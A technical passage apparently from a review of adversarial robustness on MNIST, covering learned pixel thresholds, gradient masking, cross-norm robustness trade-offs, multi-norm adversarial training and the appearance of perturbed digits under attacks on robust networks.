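The thresholds may also explain why accuracy falls so abruptly. The lower threshold equals the training budget, so an attack with a budget of 0.35 can push every black pixel slightly past it, and a typical digit has more than 600 black pixels. The response to each pixel is small, but the later layers receive all of these responses at once.

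Those later layers changed too. In the second layer, only the weights connected to the three active filters matter, and they are relatively sparse, with a wider range of values than in the ordinary network. The output layer's weights look much alike in all three networks, but its biases for the ten digits are very uneven in both robust networks and follow a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack, and that the network has become less likely to predict them.

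### Rounding the input instead

A pixel threshold does not require adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh note that binarisation, which rounds every pixel to black or white, works well against L-infinity attacks on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3, only the few pixels that start out grey, mostly along the edges of strokes, can cross the cutoff. The attacker can make the strokes a little thicker or thinner but can't add a bar across the background.

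*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) tests a related design that puts a layer of fixed threshold filters before a small convolutional network. With that layer, networks needed significantly fewer training images to become robust on test images. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the gain comes from building in the assumption that small differences in brightness do not matter on MNIST.

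Mądry and colleagues had less success when they built the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image. They do not describe the networks in detail, but the table above suggests one possible reason. A ReLU threshold blocks small changes to the background but passes on changes to the strokes, which the later layers must learn to tolerate, whereas rounding blocks both. The 2018 experiments with ordinary training were also an easier test, because the researchers set the fixed filters for changes of only 0.1.

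Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the shapes of digits. A threshold works on one pixel at a time, so it would remove just as much of the perturbation from an image whose pixels had been shuffled. The rest of the network must still recognise digits, but it may use features that people would not see as strokes.

Other robust networks also learn thresholds. Gavrikov (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, examined 71 public robust models with 13 designs, trained on three image datasets, and found many thresholding filters in their first layers. Thresholds do not provide the same defence on photographs, so they can be only part of what makes those models robust.

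### Why PGD overstated L2 resistance

Mądry and colleagues again used PGD to attack their L-infinity-trained network, this time with L2 perturbations, and reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. They noted that perturbations this large could confuse people too. The change that turned a 3 into a 5 in the first section fits within this budget. High accuracy at a budget large enough to change the digit itself was a reason to suspect that the attack was missing adversarial examples.

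Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the thresholds, using a network of the same design that they trained themselves at a budget of 0.3. Write $z_{k,i}$ for the output of threshold filter $k$ at pixel $i$, with slope $\alpha_k$ and threshold $t_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the pixel through these filters is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathbf{1}[x_i>t_k]\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{k,i}},$$

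where $\mathbf{1}[x_i>t_k]$ is 1 if the pixel is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. For a black pixel every term is zero. The other filters in the layer have very small weights, so they add only a faint signal.

An L2 step therefore barely changes the background, and the next gradient is no more useful because no background pixel has crossed a threshold. Starting from random noise does not help much either, since noise with an L2 norm of 2 spread over 784 pixels comes to about 0.07 per pixel. A perturbation with the same norm could raise eleven background pixels to 0.6, but the gradient does not indicate which eleven to choose. This is gradient masking, in which the loss appears flat from the gradients PGD uses, although a few larger changes would raise it steeply.

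Under L-infinity with a budget of 0.3, the same zero gradient is accurate. No allowed change can take a black pixel across the threshold, so the loss is flat in that direction. Gradient masking appears only when the attacker may change individual pixels by more than the training budget.

Decision-based attacks avoid the problem. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original digit while keeping the wrong answer. Some of that starting image's pixels are already across the thresholds. The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues devised, tries to change as few pixels as possible. Tramèr and Boneh ran both attacks on 1,000 test images.

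| Norm and budget | Attack | Uses gradients | Ordinary network | L-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | PGD | Yes | 0.0% | 91.1% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Boundary Attack++ | No | 13.0% | 98.5% |
| L1, 10 | Sparse descent | Yes | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| L1, 10 | Pointwise Attack | No | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| L2, 2 | PGD | Yes | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| L2, 2 | Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 10.4% | 78.4% |
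| L2, 2 | Boundary Attack | No | 31.0% | 14.0% |

Against the ordinary network, attacks without gradients are weaker, as expected, because they use less information. Against the L-infinity-trained network, the order reverses under L1 and L2. PGD leaves L2 accuracy at 78.1%, slightly higher than it leaves a network trained on L2 attacks, while the Boundary Attack leaves 14.0%. The L-infinity-trained network classifies 11.3% of images correctly under all three L2 attacks, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary network. L-infinity training therefore added almost no L2 robustness at a budget of 2, less than half of 4.5. The original network has the same weakness. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests by Schott and colleagues in which L2 attacks reduced its accuracy to 35%.

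Tramèr and Boneh also plotted the loss around two digits, over combinations of two perturbations, one found by PGD and the other by a decision-based attack. The surface looks like a staircase, with flat areas and abrupt rises. The decision-based attack succeeded with a perturbation at right angles to the one that PGD explored.

However, counting threshold filters is not a reliable test for masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) examines MNIST networks trained against several norms at once. Sparse filters and weakness to gradient-free attacks often occurred together, but the number of sparse filters was not consistently related to masking. Some networks with more of these filters resisted decision-based attacks better than networks with fewer.

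### The elastic-net attack

Sharma and Chen had already bypassed the thresholds in 2017 without using the robust network's gradients. They built adversarial examples against three undefended networks of the same design and tested them on the robust one. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained for the same task. The gradients came from the undefended networks, so the thresholds could not mask them.

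Their method, the elastic-net attack, looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$c\,f(x',t)+\beta\,\|x'-x\|_1+\|x'-x\|_2^2,$$

with all pixels between 0 and 1. The term $f$ falls as the logit of the wrong digit $t$ rises above the others, until it leads by a chosen margin. A larger margin makes transfer more likely but requires a larger perturbation. The constant $c$ sets how much fooling the networks counts against keeping the change small. The L1 term favours concentrating the change on few pixels, and with $\beta=0$ the method is the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. These are the untargeted results on 1,000 random test digits, with sizes averaged over the successful examples.

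| Attack | Margin | Success | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| Elastic-net | 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net | 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net | 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| PGD, budget 0.8 | none | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

At a margin of 10, the elastic-net attack succeeded eight times as often as the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its total change to the image was smaller. Its largest pixel changes were about twice as big, which fits the threshold explanation, since a few large changes can cross a threshold even when many small ones would not. Its L2 norm was also larger, so the comparison is not exact. But when the attacks aimed at a particular wrong digit with a margin of 50, the elastic-net attack succeeded more often (98.5% against 92.9%) with a smaller L2 norm (7.7 against 8.0).

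Sharma and Chen concluded that their examples had minimal visual distortion. Their examples do look much cleaner than PGD images with the same largest pixel change, because PGD covers the whole image with noise. But the untargeted examples they print use a margin of 10, at which fewer than half of the attempts worked. At a margin of 50 nearly all worked, but the average L2 norm was 5.8, more than enough to redraw a 3 as a 5. They also judged the images themselves rather than asking other people which digits they saw. The experiment shows that L-infinity is a poor measure of visible change, but it doesn't establish that barely visible changes fool the network on most digits.

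Every successful attack in the table also far exceeds the public contest's limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen call that limit unrealistic, since a real attacker need not respect it. Tramèr and Boneh think it somewhat unfair to describe the network as overfitted to L-infinity, because it does what it was trained to do.

### Are the L-infinity gradients masked too?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this kind of adversarial training masks gradients even in the norm it trains against. They rely on a common warning sign. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step, so if it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading.

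Their evidence comes from a network with one hidden layer, trained with PGD against L2 perturbations on artificial data in which the two classes lie on parallel planes. Near the planes, the gradient was almost zero but pointed the right way. Just off them, it curved sideways. PGD moved along the plane and stopped short of the boundary between the classes. A single full-length step reached the boundary, as did an iterative attack that uses only the gradient's direction. They concluded that the network had overfitted to the details of PGD.

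That mechanism is less likely to affect the MNIST network. L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so small gradients do not shorten its steps. The network also doesn't show the warning sign, since one sign step left its accuracy at 95.6%, while PGD with many steps and starts lowered it to 89.3%. In the MNIST tests by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell at a budget of 0.5, the single step left 39% accuracy and the iterative attack left 0%.

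Attacks that don't use gradients are a more direct check. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, Boundary Attack++ was far weaker than PGD under L-infinity. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell devised a simpler method, which moves each of the digit's pixels by at most 0.3 towards another test image, checks whether the network's classification changes, and repeats this for every other test image. This reduced the network's accuracy to 90.6%, lower than PGD achieved from a single random start but higher than PGD achieved with 100 steps and 20 starts. A single run of PGD therefore misses some adversarial examples, but repeated runs find most of those that other methods have found. Under L-infinity there is no sign of a gap like the one under L2, where switching to a decision-based attack reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 14.0%.

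## What L2 training learns, and why robustness in one norm does not carry over

The thresholds that protect the black background against L-infinity attacks do not protect it against L2 attacks. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can turn any four pixels from black to white. L2 adversarial training uses the same min-max procedure as L-infinity training, with steps along the gradient instead of its sign, but produces a very different network.

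### Accuracy and filters of L2-trained networks

Tsipras and colleagues used the same network design as Mądry and colleagues. They trained networks at three L2 budgets and attacked each within its own budget. Their ordinarily trained network classified 99.31% of clean test images correctly.

| L2 budget | L2-trained, clean | L2-trained, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.41% | 97.70% | 94.67% |
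| 1.5 | 99.24% | 88.59% | 56.42% |
| 2.5 | 97.79% | 63.73% | 46.36% |

Adversarial training at the smallest budget slightly improved clean accuracy. The benefit was clearer when the training set was only a small part of MNIST, where the attacked images seem to work as extra training data. On the full training set, clean accuracy fell as the budget grew.

The figures for the ordinary network are probably too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network of this design to 7.0% at a budget of 1.5 and to zero at 2.5. L2-trained networks stay much more accurate under strong attacks. At a budget of 2, Tramèr and Boneh measured 71.8% accuracy on their network, and Croce and Hein measured 67.6% on another. A third network, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation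 Models* by Maini, Wong and Kolter, kept 69.2% at the same budget.

Maini and colleagues also found, as Mądry and colleagues had, that many first-layer filters in their L-infinity-trained network had a single non-zero weight. Their L2-trained and L1-trained networks had no such filters. The first layer of the L2-trained network therefore combines neighbouring pixels, so it could respond to edges or pieces of strokes. This fits the linear theory, in which L2 training spreads weight over many pixels, but it doesn't confirm that the network has learned strokes.

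Nobody appears to have traced the later layers or output biases of an L2-trained MNIST network, as Mądry and colleagues did for L-infinity. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares the last hidden layer's responses to clean and attacked digits under different kinds of training. This measures how far an attack moves the representation but doesn't show which features of a digit the network uses.

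Somewhat surprisingly, L2 training does not produce thresholds. Tramèr and Boneh point out that thresholds would have served its training objective better, since gradient masking gave their L-infinity-trained network a lower loss under L2 PGD than the network trained on that attack. But the Boundary Attack, which exposed the masking, left the L2-trained network with 81.7% accuracy, higher than the 74.7% that PGD left. L2 training found a worse solution to its own optimisation problem, and the network was much more robust as a result. The min-max formula does not guarantee this outcome when PGD only approximates the true maximum.

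### Every network under every attack

Tramèr and Boneh tested four networks on 1,000 test images, with budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. An image counts as correct in a norm only if the network withstands every attack they tried in that norm. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack in all three norms.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
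|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |

Much of the robustness carries over between L1 and L2, but at these budgets almost none carries over between either of them and L-infinity. Maini and colleagues found much the same. Their L2-trained network was 0.4% accurate under L-infinity attacks, and their L-infinity-trained network was 13.6% accurate under L2 attacks. They restarted most attacks ten times from different points. Under L1 attacks their L2-trained network was only 43.4% accurate, so the 68.0% in the table may be too high.

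Croce and Hein's L2-trained network kept 0.8% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of only 0.25, which supports the 0.4% measured at 0.3. They also attacked the L-infinity-trained network that Mądry and colleagues released, and reduced its accuracy to 0.2%, or one image out of 500, at an L2 budget of 2. The 11.3% in the table was measured on a different network, but the attacks used there probably also missed some adversarial examples.

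Their attack, FAB, uses gradients but works despite the thresholds. It approximates the boundary between the correct digit and another digit by a flat surface, using the gradient of the difference between their logits. It then moves to that surface by the shortest route in the chosen norm that keeps all pixels between 0 and 1, with a bias towards the original image. Once the network's prediction changes, the attack moves part of the way back and searches again from there for a smaller perturbation.

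Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success to ignoring the gradient's length and using only its direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because L2 PGD also divides the gradient by its length. The length of FAB's steps may also help. FAB estimates the distance to the boundary as the logit difference divided by the gradient's length, so a small gradient leads to a long step, which can move pixels across a threshold. More starting points also made FAB stronger. It left 15.6% accuracy with one start, 1.8% with ten and 0.2% with a hundred, while PGD with a hundred starts left 57.8%.

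A table with one budget per norm also doesn't show how robust a network is at smaller budgets. Croce and Hein report the average size of the smallest perturbations that FAB found.

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.066 | 1.00 | 6.04 |
| L-infinity | 0.326 | 1.12 | 3.36 |
| L2 | 0.170 | 2.24 | 12.16 |

L2 training more than doubled the average in every norm. At an L-infinity budget of 0.15, the L2-trained network still classified 72.0% of images correctly, while the ordinary network classified only 2.4% correctly at 0.11. So L2 training provides L-infinity robustness, but only at budgets well below 0.3. L-infinity training increased the average fivefold in L-infinity but by only 12% in L2, and nearly halved it in L1.

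Part of this asymmetry is geometric. An L2 budget of 2 includes every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 0.071, because the L2 norm of such a perturbation is at most 2. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 includes all perturbations with an L2 norm up to 0.3, but not all larger ones, because an L2 attacker can put the entire change into one pixel.

Geometry alone doesn't explain why L-infinity training provides so little L2 robustness on MNIST. Maini and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and the other with an L2 budget of 0.5. The largest perturbation within that L-infinity budget has an L2 norm about 3.3 times the L2 budget. For the MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 2, the ratio is 4.2. Although these ratios are similar, the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 57.3% accuracy under L2 attacks, close to the L2-trained network's 61.6%. A likely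 reason for the difference between the datasets is that MNIST's nearly binary pixels make thresholds possible.

Results on larger photographs also differ from those on MNIST. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. L2 training led to slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training under L-infinity attacks, but higher accuracy under all the others, including elastic deformations of the image. They recommend testing a range of budgets for each type of attack, since a single badly chosen budget can make one type look much stronger than another.

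### One strong feature and many weak ones

The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues have one strong feature and 900 weak ones that average 0.1 in the label's direction. These data make it possible to calculate exactly when robustness in one norm excludes robustness in another. The table compares a classifier that uses only the strong feature with one that uses only the sum of the weak ones.

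| Attack | Strong feature only | Sum of weak features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.9% |
| L-infinity, budget 0.2 | 95% | 0.1% |
| L1, budget 2 | 0% | 99.8% |
| L2, budget 2 | 0% | 84% |

The weak features sum to 90 on average in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 30. An L-infinity attack of size 0.2 can move this sum by 180, an L2 attack of size 2 by 60, and an L1 attack of size 2 by only 2. The L2 or L1 attack can instead put its whole perturbation on the strong feature and reverse its sign.

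Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can be robust to both L-infinity and L1 attacks at these budgets, even one that combines the two kinds of feature. The proof compares two attacked examples.

If the L-infinity attacker subtracts 0.2 from every weak feature of an example labelled $+1$, the weak features look like those of a $-1$ example, while the strong feature still points to $+1$. If the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an example labelled $-1$, which requires an L1 perturbation of exactly 2, the strong feature again points to $+1$ and the weak ones to $-1$. The two perturbed examples have the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so no classifier can tell them apart.

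Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ when the strong feature comes from a $+1$ example and the weak ones from a $-1$ example, and let $p_{-+}$ be the same probability for the reverse combination. With both labels equally common, the accuracies under attack satisfy

$$A_\infty \le \tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}), \qquad A_1 \le \tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-}).$$

Adding the two gives $A_\infty + A_1 \le 1$. The average accuracy is therefore at most 50%, which a classifier that always predicts $+1$ achieves. Tramèr and Boneh call such perturbation types mutually exclusive.

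Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2, which is its own dual. The proof still works for L-infinity and L2 if the L2 budget is 2, because changing one feature by 2 has size 2 in both L1 and L2. It fails for smaller budgets. If the L1 or L2 budget is below 1, no attacker can reverse the strong feature, and the classifier that uses only that feature keeps 95% accuracy under both that attack and the L-infinity attack. So whether a classifier can have both kinds of robustness on these data depends on the budgets as well as the norms. Tramèr and Boneh also credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with showing an earlier trade-off between L-infinity and L2 robustness, for data on two concentric spheres.

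The theorem proves nothing about handwritten digits, because it requires one attack that completely reverses the evidence in the weak features, another that completely reverses the evidence in the strong one, and no other evidence in the input. On MNIST, an L-infinity attack of 0.3 cannot remove the contrast between ink and background, so the shape of the digit remains. Tramèr and Boneh note that their data are much simpler than real images, and that such results need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The toy model is only a possible explanation for the pattern in the cross-norm table.

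### Training against several norms at once

If no single norm is enough, the obvious remedy is to train against several. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions, which replace the inner maximum of adversarial training with

$$\text{max: } \max_{p}\,\max_{\delta\in S_p} L(\theta,x+\delta,y), \qquad \text{avg: } \frac13\sum_{p}\max_{\delta\in S_p} L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where $S_p$ is the budget in norm $p$, for L-infinity, L1 and L2. Both run a separate attack in each norm. The "max" version trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss, and the "avg" version trains on all three. Either makes training about three times as expensive.

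The "max" network withstood all attacks on 52.4% of images and the "avg" network on 49.9%. A network that matched the best single-norm network in every norm, and failed on the same images each time, would reach 71.8%. Both networks fall well short of that, but the strict exclusion in the theorem clearly doesn't hold here, because the "max" network's accuracies under L-infinity and L1 attacks (71.7% and 62.6%) add up to well over 100%.

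Gradient masking caused part of the shortfall. Both networks learned thresholds to resist the L-infinity attacks, and these kept PGD from finding L1 and L2 adversarial examples during training. The "max" network had 75.7% accuracy under L2 PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on attacks that do not use gradients, which takes a lot of computation, or extending methods that prove robustness to several norms.

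Maini and colleagues improved the result in 2020 with another gradient-based method, multi steepest descent, which builds one perturbation instead of three. At each step, it tries an L-infinity step, an L2 step and an L1 step from the current perturbation, moves each result back within that norm's budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next step starts from there and may use a different norm. The "max" scheme compares the norms only after each attack has finished.

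Comparing the results requires some care because the two groups tested with different attacks. Maini and colleagues used more types of attack, with ten random restarts for most of them. They also trained their own "max" and "avg" networks, and retested their best network with a lighter set of attacks similar to Tramèr and Boneh's.

| Training | Attacks | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
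|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg, 2019 | Lighter | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Max, 2019 | Lighter | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| Multi steepest descent | Lighter | 98.3% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| Avg, 2020 | Heavier | 99.1% | 65.2% | 39.2% | 60.1% | 34.9% |
| Max, 2020 | Heavier | 98.6% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 61.9% | 42.1% |
| Multi steepest descent | Heavier | 98.3% | 62.7% | 65.0% | 67.9% | 58.4% |

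Under either set of attacks, multi steepest descent beats the better of the two older schemes by 13 to 16 points. It was also easier to train: in a quick test with four attacks, about 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for it gave more than 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for "max" gave more than 40% accuracy. They had to stop training "max" after the fourth pass through the data to get good results, because further training favoured L-infinity robustness and left the network vulnerable to decision-based attacks.

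In another experiment, they left L2 out of multi steepest descent and trained only against L-infinity and L1. Accuracy under L2 PGD fell by just 2%. A linear classifier suggests why. An L-infinity attack can lower its margin by 0.3 times the L1 norm of the weights $w$, and an L1 attack by 10 times the largest weight. If a margin $m$ survives both, then

$$\|w\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{m}{0.3}\cdot\frac{m}{10} = \frac{m^2}{3}.$$

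The L2 distance to the boundary, $m/\|w\|_2$, is therefore at least $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. Robustness in L1 and L-infinity thus guarantees robustness to L2 perturbations over most of a budget of 2. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it shows that L2 robustness need not conflict with robustness in the other two norms.

Accuracy under all three norms is still measured against an attacker who uses one norm per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who divide the budget between two kinds of change. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norms does not help the attacker, because the damage is a weighted average of what each would do alone. On CIFAR-10, mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. They did not try mixed norms on MNIST because of the gradient masking. But when they combined L-infinity changes with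 small rotations and shifts of the digits, the accuracy of a network trained on both kinds of attack fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Some later work on MNIST measures certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the budget. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) reports certified accuracy on MNIST across L1, L2 and L-infinity together, about 20% better than other multi-norm methods. These results are not directly comparable with figures such as 58.4%, because a certified figure is a lower bound on robustness, while 58.4% is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also includes multi-norm training on MNIST, but it varies the amount of data and the signal strength to test a theory rather than to set a record.

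Most recent attempts to improve multi-norm robustness use colour photographs. *S2O* (2026) reports accuracy under all three norms on CIFAR-10. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) still uses multi steepest descent as a baseline on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and raises accuracy under all three norms from 15.21% to 18.23%. For MNIST at budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10, no newer result appears to have replaced the 58.4% from 2020.

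## Large perturbations of robust models and the digits they resemble

Robust accuracy measures how often attacks fail but doesn't show what successful adversarial examples look like. Tsipras and colleagues displayed some of these examples and found that attacks on robust networks tend to produce features of another class, and that the altered images "can often be perceived as samples from that class". Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original. On MNIST, attacking a robust network would then change a digit's strokes to resemble another digit. The evidence is mostly pictures, so its strength depends largely on how large the changes were and who judged them.

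### Attacks larger than the training budget

Tsipras and colleagues compared an ordinary network with their L-infinity-trained and L2-trained networks. They ran PGD on each network to find the image with the highest loss within a fixed distance of a test digit. This attack continues after the network's prediction changes, usually until it reaches the distance limit, unlike a search for the minimal perturbation.

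Tsipras and colleagues mostly used larger perturbation budgets for the pictures than for training, to make the changes visible. The table covers their two photograph datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal.

| Dataset | L2, training | L2, pictures | L-infinity, training | L-infinity, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
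| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The MNIST budgets are the closest to those used in training, but an L2 budget of 4 is still nearly enough to turn a 3 into a 5. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations of this size can change an image's true class, and that training against them would be impossible.

This limits what we can conclude from the pictures. If an attack turns a 9 into an image that people read as a 7, and the network also classifies it as a 7, the network has made no mistake. The picture shows that the network's gradient leads towards 7s, but its mistakes at smaller budgets may look quite different. The L2-trained network misclassified 11.4% of test digits under attack at its training budget of 1.5, and the published pictures include none of these.

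### Gradient maps

Tsipras and colleagues also displayed the input gradients, showing positive values in blue and negative values in red, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. One set of maps uses ten randomly chosen digits. The robust networks' gradients aligned well with features that people notice, such as edges, while the ordinary network's looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues describe these experiments as "only exploratory".

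For the L-infinity-trained network, pixel thresholds could explain much of this alignment. If the network learned thresholds like those Mądry and colleagues found, black pixels have almost no gradient, so nearly all of the gradient lies on the strokes. The map would then show the digit's outline even if the later layers responded to the strokes haphazardly. This is an inference from the thresholds, and nobody appears to have tested it on these maps.

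An attack can erase the strokes of a 3 by following a gradient that traces them. To turn the 3 into an 8, it also needs a gradient in the two gaps on the left, where the pixels are black. An L2-trained network can have a gradient there because L2 training does not seem to produce thresholds that would block it. A gradient map that shows strokes the digit lacks is therefore better evidence of meaningful features than one that only traces the existing strokes.

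### The altered digits

The main set of pictures uses an L2 budget of 4 for all three networks, so the differences between their images are not due to budget. The pictures show altered versions of two MNIST digits, a 4 and a 9. The digit printed with each image appears to be the network's prediction, although the captions contain no explanation of it. All three networks classified their altered 4 as an 8. The ordinary network classified its altered 9 as a 4, and both robust networks classified theirs as a 7.

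A network's prediction doesn't show whether a perturbed image resembles the predicted digit. In the example of the 4, the ordinary and robust networks all classified their perturbed images as an 8. Tsipras and colleagues saw a noisy version of the original in the ordinary network's image, but features of a new class in the robust networks' images.

Two more sets of pictures, one for each norm, show nine digits each. The printed labels indicate how many of the nine answers changed.

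| Training | L-infinity attack, budget 0.3 | L2 attack, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 9 |
| L-infinity, budget 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| L2, budget 1.5 | 5 | 9 |

Under L-infinity attacks, the L-infinity-trained network changed its answer on only one digit, a 3 that it classified as an 8. This is consistent with its robust accuracy of about 90%. The 3 is the only one of these MNIST pictures in which a robust network fails within the norm and budget of its training. Changes to the existing strokes and their grey edges may explain the error better than the addition of the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8, because an attack with a budget of 0.3 can draw those strokes only faintly, and a threshold at 0.3 would remove them.

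The L2-trained network's predictions stayed the same on four of the nine digits under L-infinity attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's L2-trained network had only 0.4% accuracy at the same attack budget, and at that accuracy four unchanged predictions out of nine would be extremely unlikely. The two networks had different training budgets, which may explain the discrepancy, but the attack used to make the pictures may also have been fairly weak. In that case, a stronger attack might have produced images that look different.

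### How a gradient draws a stroke

PGD changes the pixels that most affect the loss, so the altered image depends on how the gradient is divided between strokes and noise. To see how much this can matter in a simplified case, suppose the gradient is a weighted sum of two patterns, each with L2 length 1 before weighting. One is a bar of 20 pixels across a gap in a 3, and the other is speckle spread evenly over all 784 pixels. The attack moves a distance of 4 along the gradient, and we ignore the limits on pixel values and the small overlap between the patterns.

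| Weight of speckle relative to bar | Change to each bar pixel | Change to each speckle pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

Both perturbations have the same L2 norm. With the larger weight on speckle, the bar is barely stronger than the noise around it, and a person would probably see a dirty 3. With the smaller weight, the bar is nearly white and the speckle is almost invisible.

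The same mixture explains why an ordinary network can change its answer long before any stroke visibly changes. Suppose the answer changes when the loss has risen by 4 units, and moving a distance of 1 along the bar alone raises the loss by 1 unit. If speckle has five times the bar's weight, the loss rises by $\sqrt{1^2+5^2}\approx 5.1$ units per unit of distance, so the answer changes after a distance of only 0.8, when the bar has a brightness of 0.03. If speckle has a fifth of the bar's weight, the answer changes after a distance of 3.9, when the bar has a brightness of 0.86.

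Adversarial training plausibly moves a network from the first case towards the second. PGD exploits the speckle, and the network can reduce its response to speckle with little loss of accuracy because speckle hardly helps to tell a 3 from an 8. Reducing its response to the bar would lower accuracy more. Real networks are not linear, and their gradients change as the image is perturbed, so the calculation illustrates a mechanism but does not predict exactly what the pictures look like.

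Measured distances suggest that L2-trained networks are somewhere between the two cases. The smallest L2 perturbations that Croce and Hein found were equivalent, on average, to flipping one pixel for an ordinary network and five for an L2-trained one. If an attack is allowed the equivalent of sixteen flips, it can usually change even a robust network's prediction well before reaching that limit, then use the remainder to make the new digit clearer. A stroke visible in the finished image may therefore have been too faint to see when the prediction changed.

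### L2 attacks on an L-infinity-trained network

Mądry and colleagues had published similar pictures in 2017. They attacked their L-infinity-trained network with an L2 budget of 4 and showed five examples. The network classified two altered 9s as a 7 and a 4, two altered 8s as a 5 and a 3, and an altered 2 as a 3. According to the caption, the changes are "significant enough to cause misclassification by humans too".

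The thresholds may explain these images, because they leave L2 PGD with almost no gradient from black pixels. The attack should therefore mostly darken strokes and alter their grey edges. Darkening a white pixel from 1 to 0.3, the lower threshold, uses 0.49 of the squared L2 budget of 16, so the attack can do this to 32 pixels, enough to remove a piece of stroke two pixels wide and sixteen long.

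Four of the five printed changes can be made mostly by erasing. Removing the left sides of an 8 leaves a 3, and removing its upper right and lower left leaves a 5. A 9 resembles a 4 without the top of its loop, and a 7 without the left and bottom of the loop. Only the change from 2 to 3 clearly needs new ink. This fits the threshold account, but five examples are too few to establish it, and we can't tell from the network's answers which pixels changed. The 4 that Tsipras and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network classified as an 8 is a possible counterexample, because turning a 4 into an 8 would require new strokes.

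Tsipras and colleagues argue that their images are evidence against gradient masking. They reason that if following the gradient eventually produces images of other classes, a network's robustness is less likely to come from gradients that are unsuitable for attacks. This is reasonable for L2-trained networks under L2 attacks, where PGD was more effective than the decision-based Boundary Attack in Tramèr and Boneh's tests.

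The pictures PGD found are less convincing evidence of what generally fools the L-infinity-trained network under L2 attacks. A gradient can help PGD erase ink without helping it add ink. If so, PGD would find some meaningful images but miss many other adversarial examples. At an L2 budget of 4, PGD failed to change the network's answer on four of nine digits. Adversarial examples almost certainly existed for those four too, because better attacks fooled Mądry and colleagues' released network on nearly every digit at a budget of 2.

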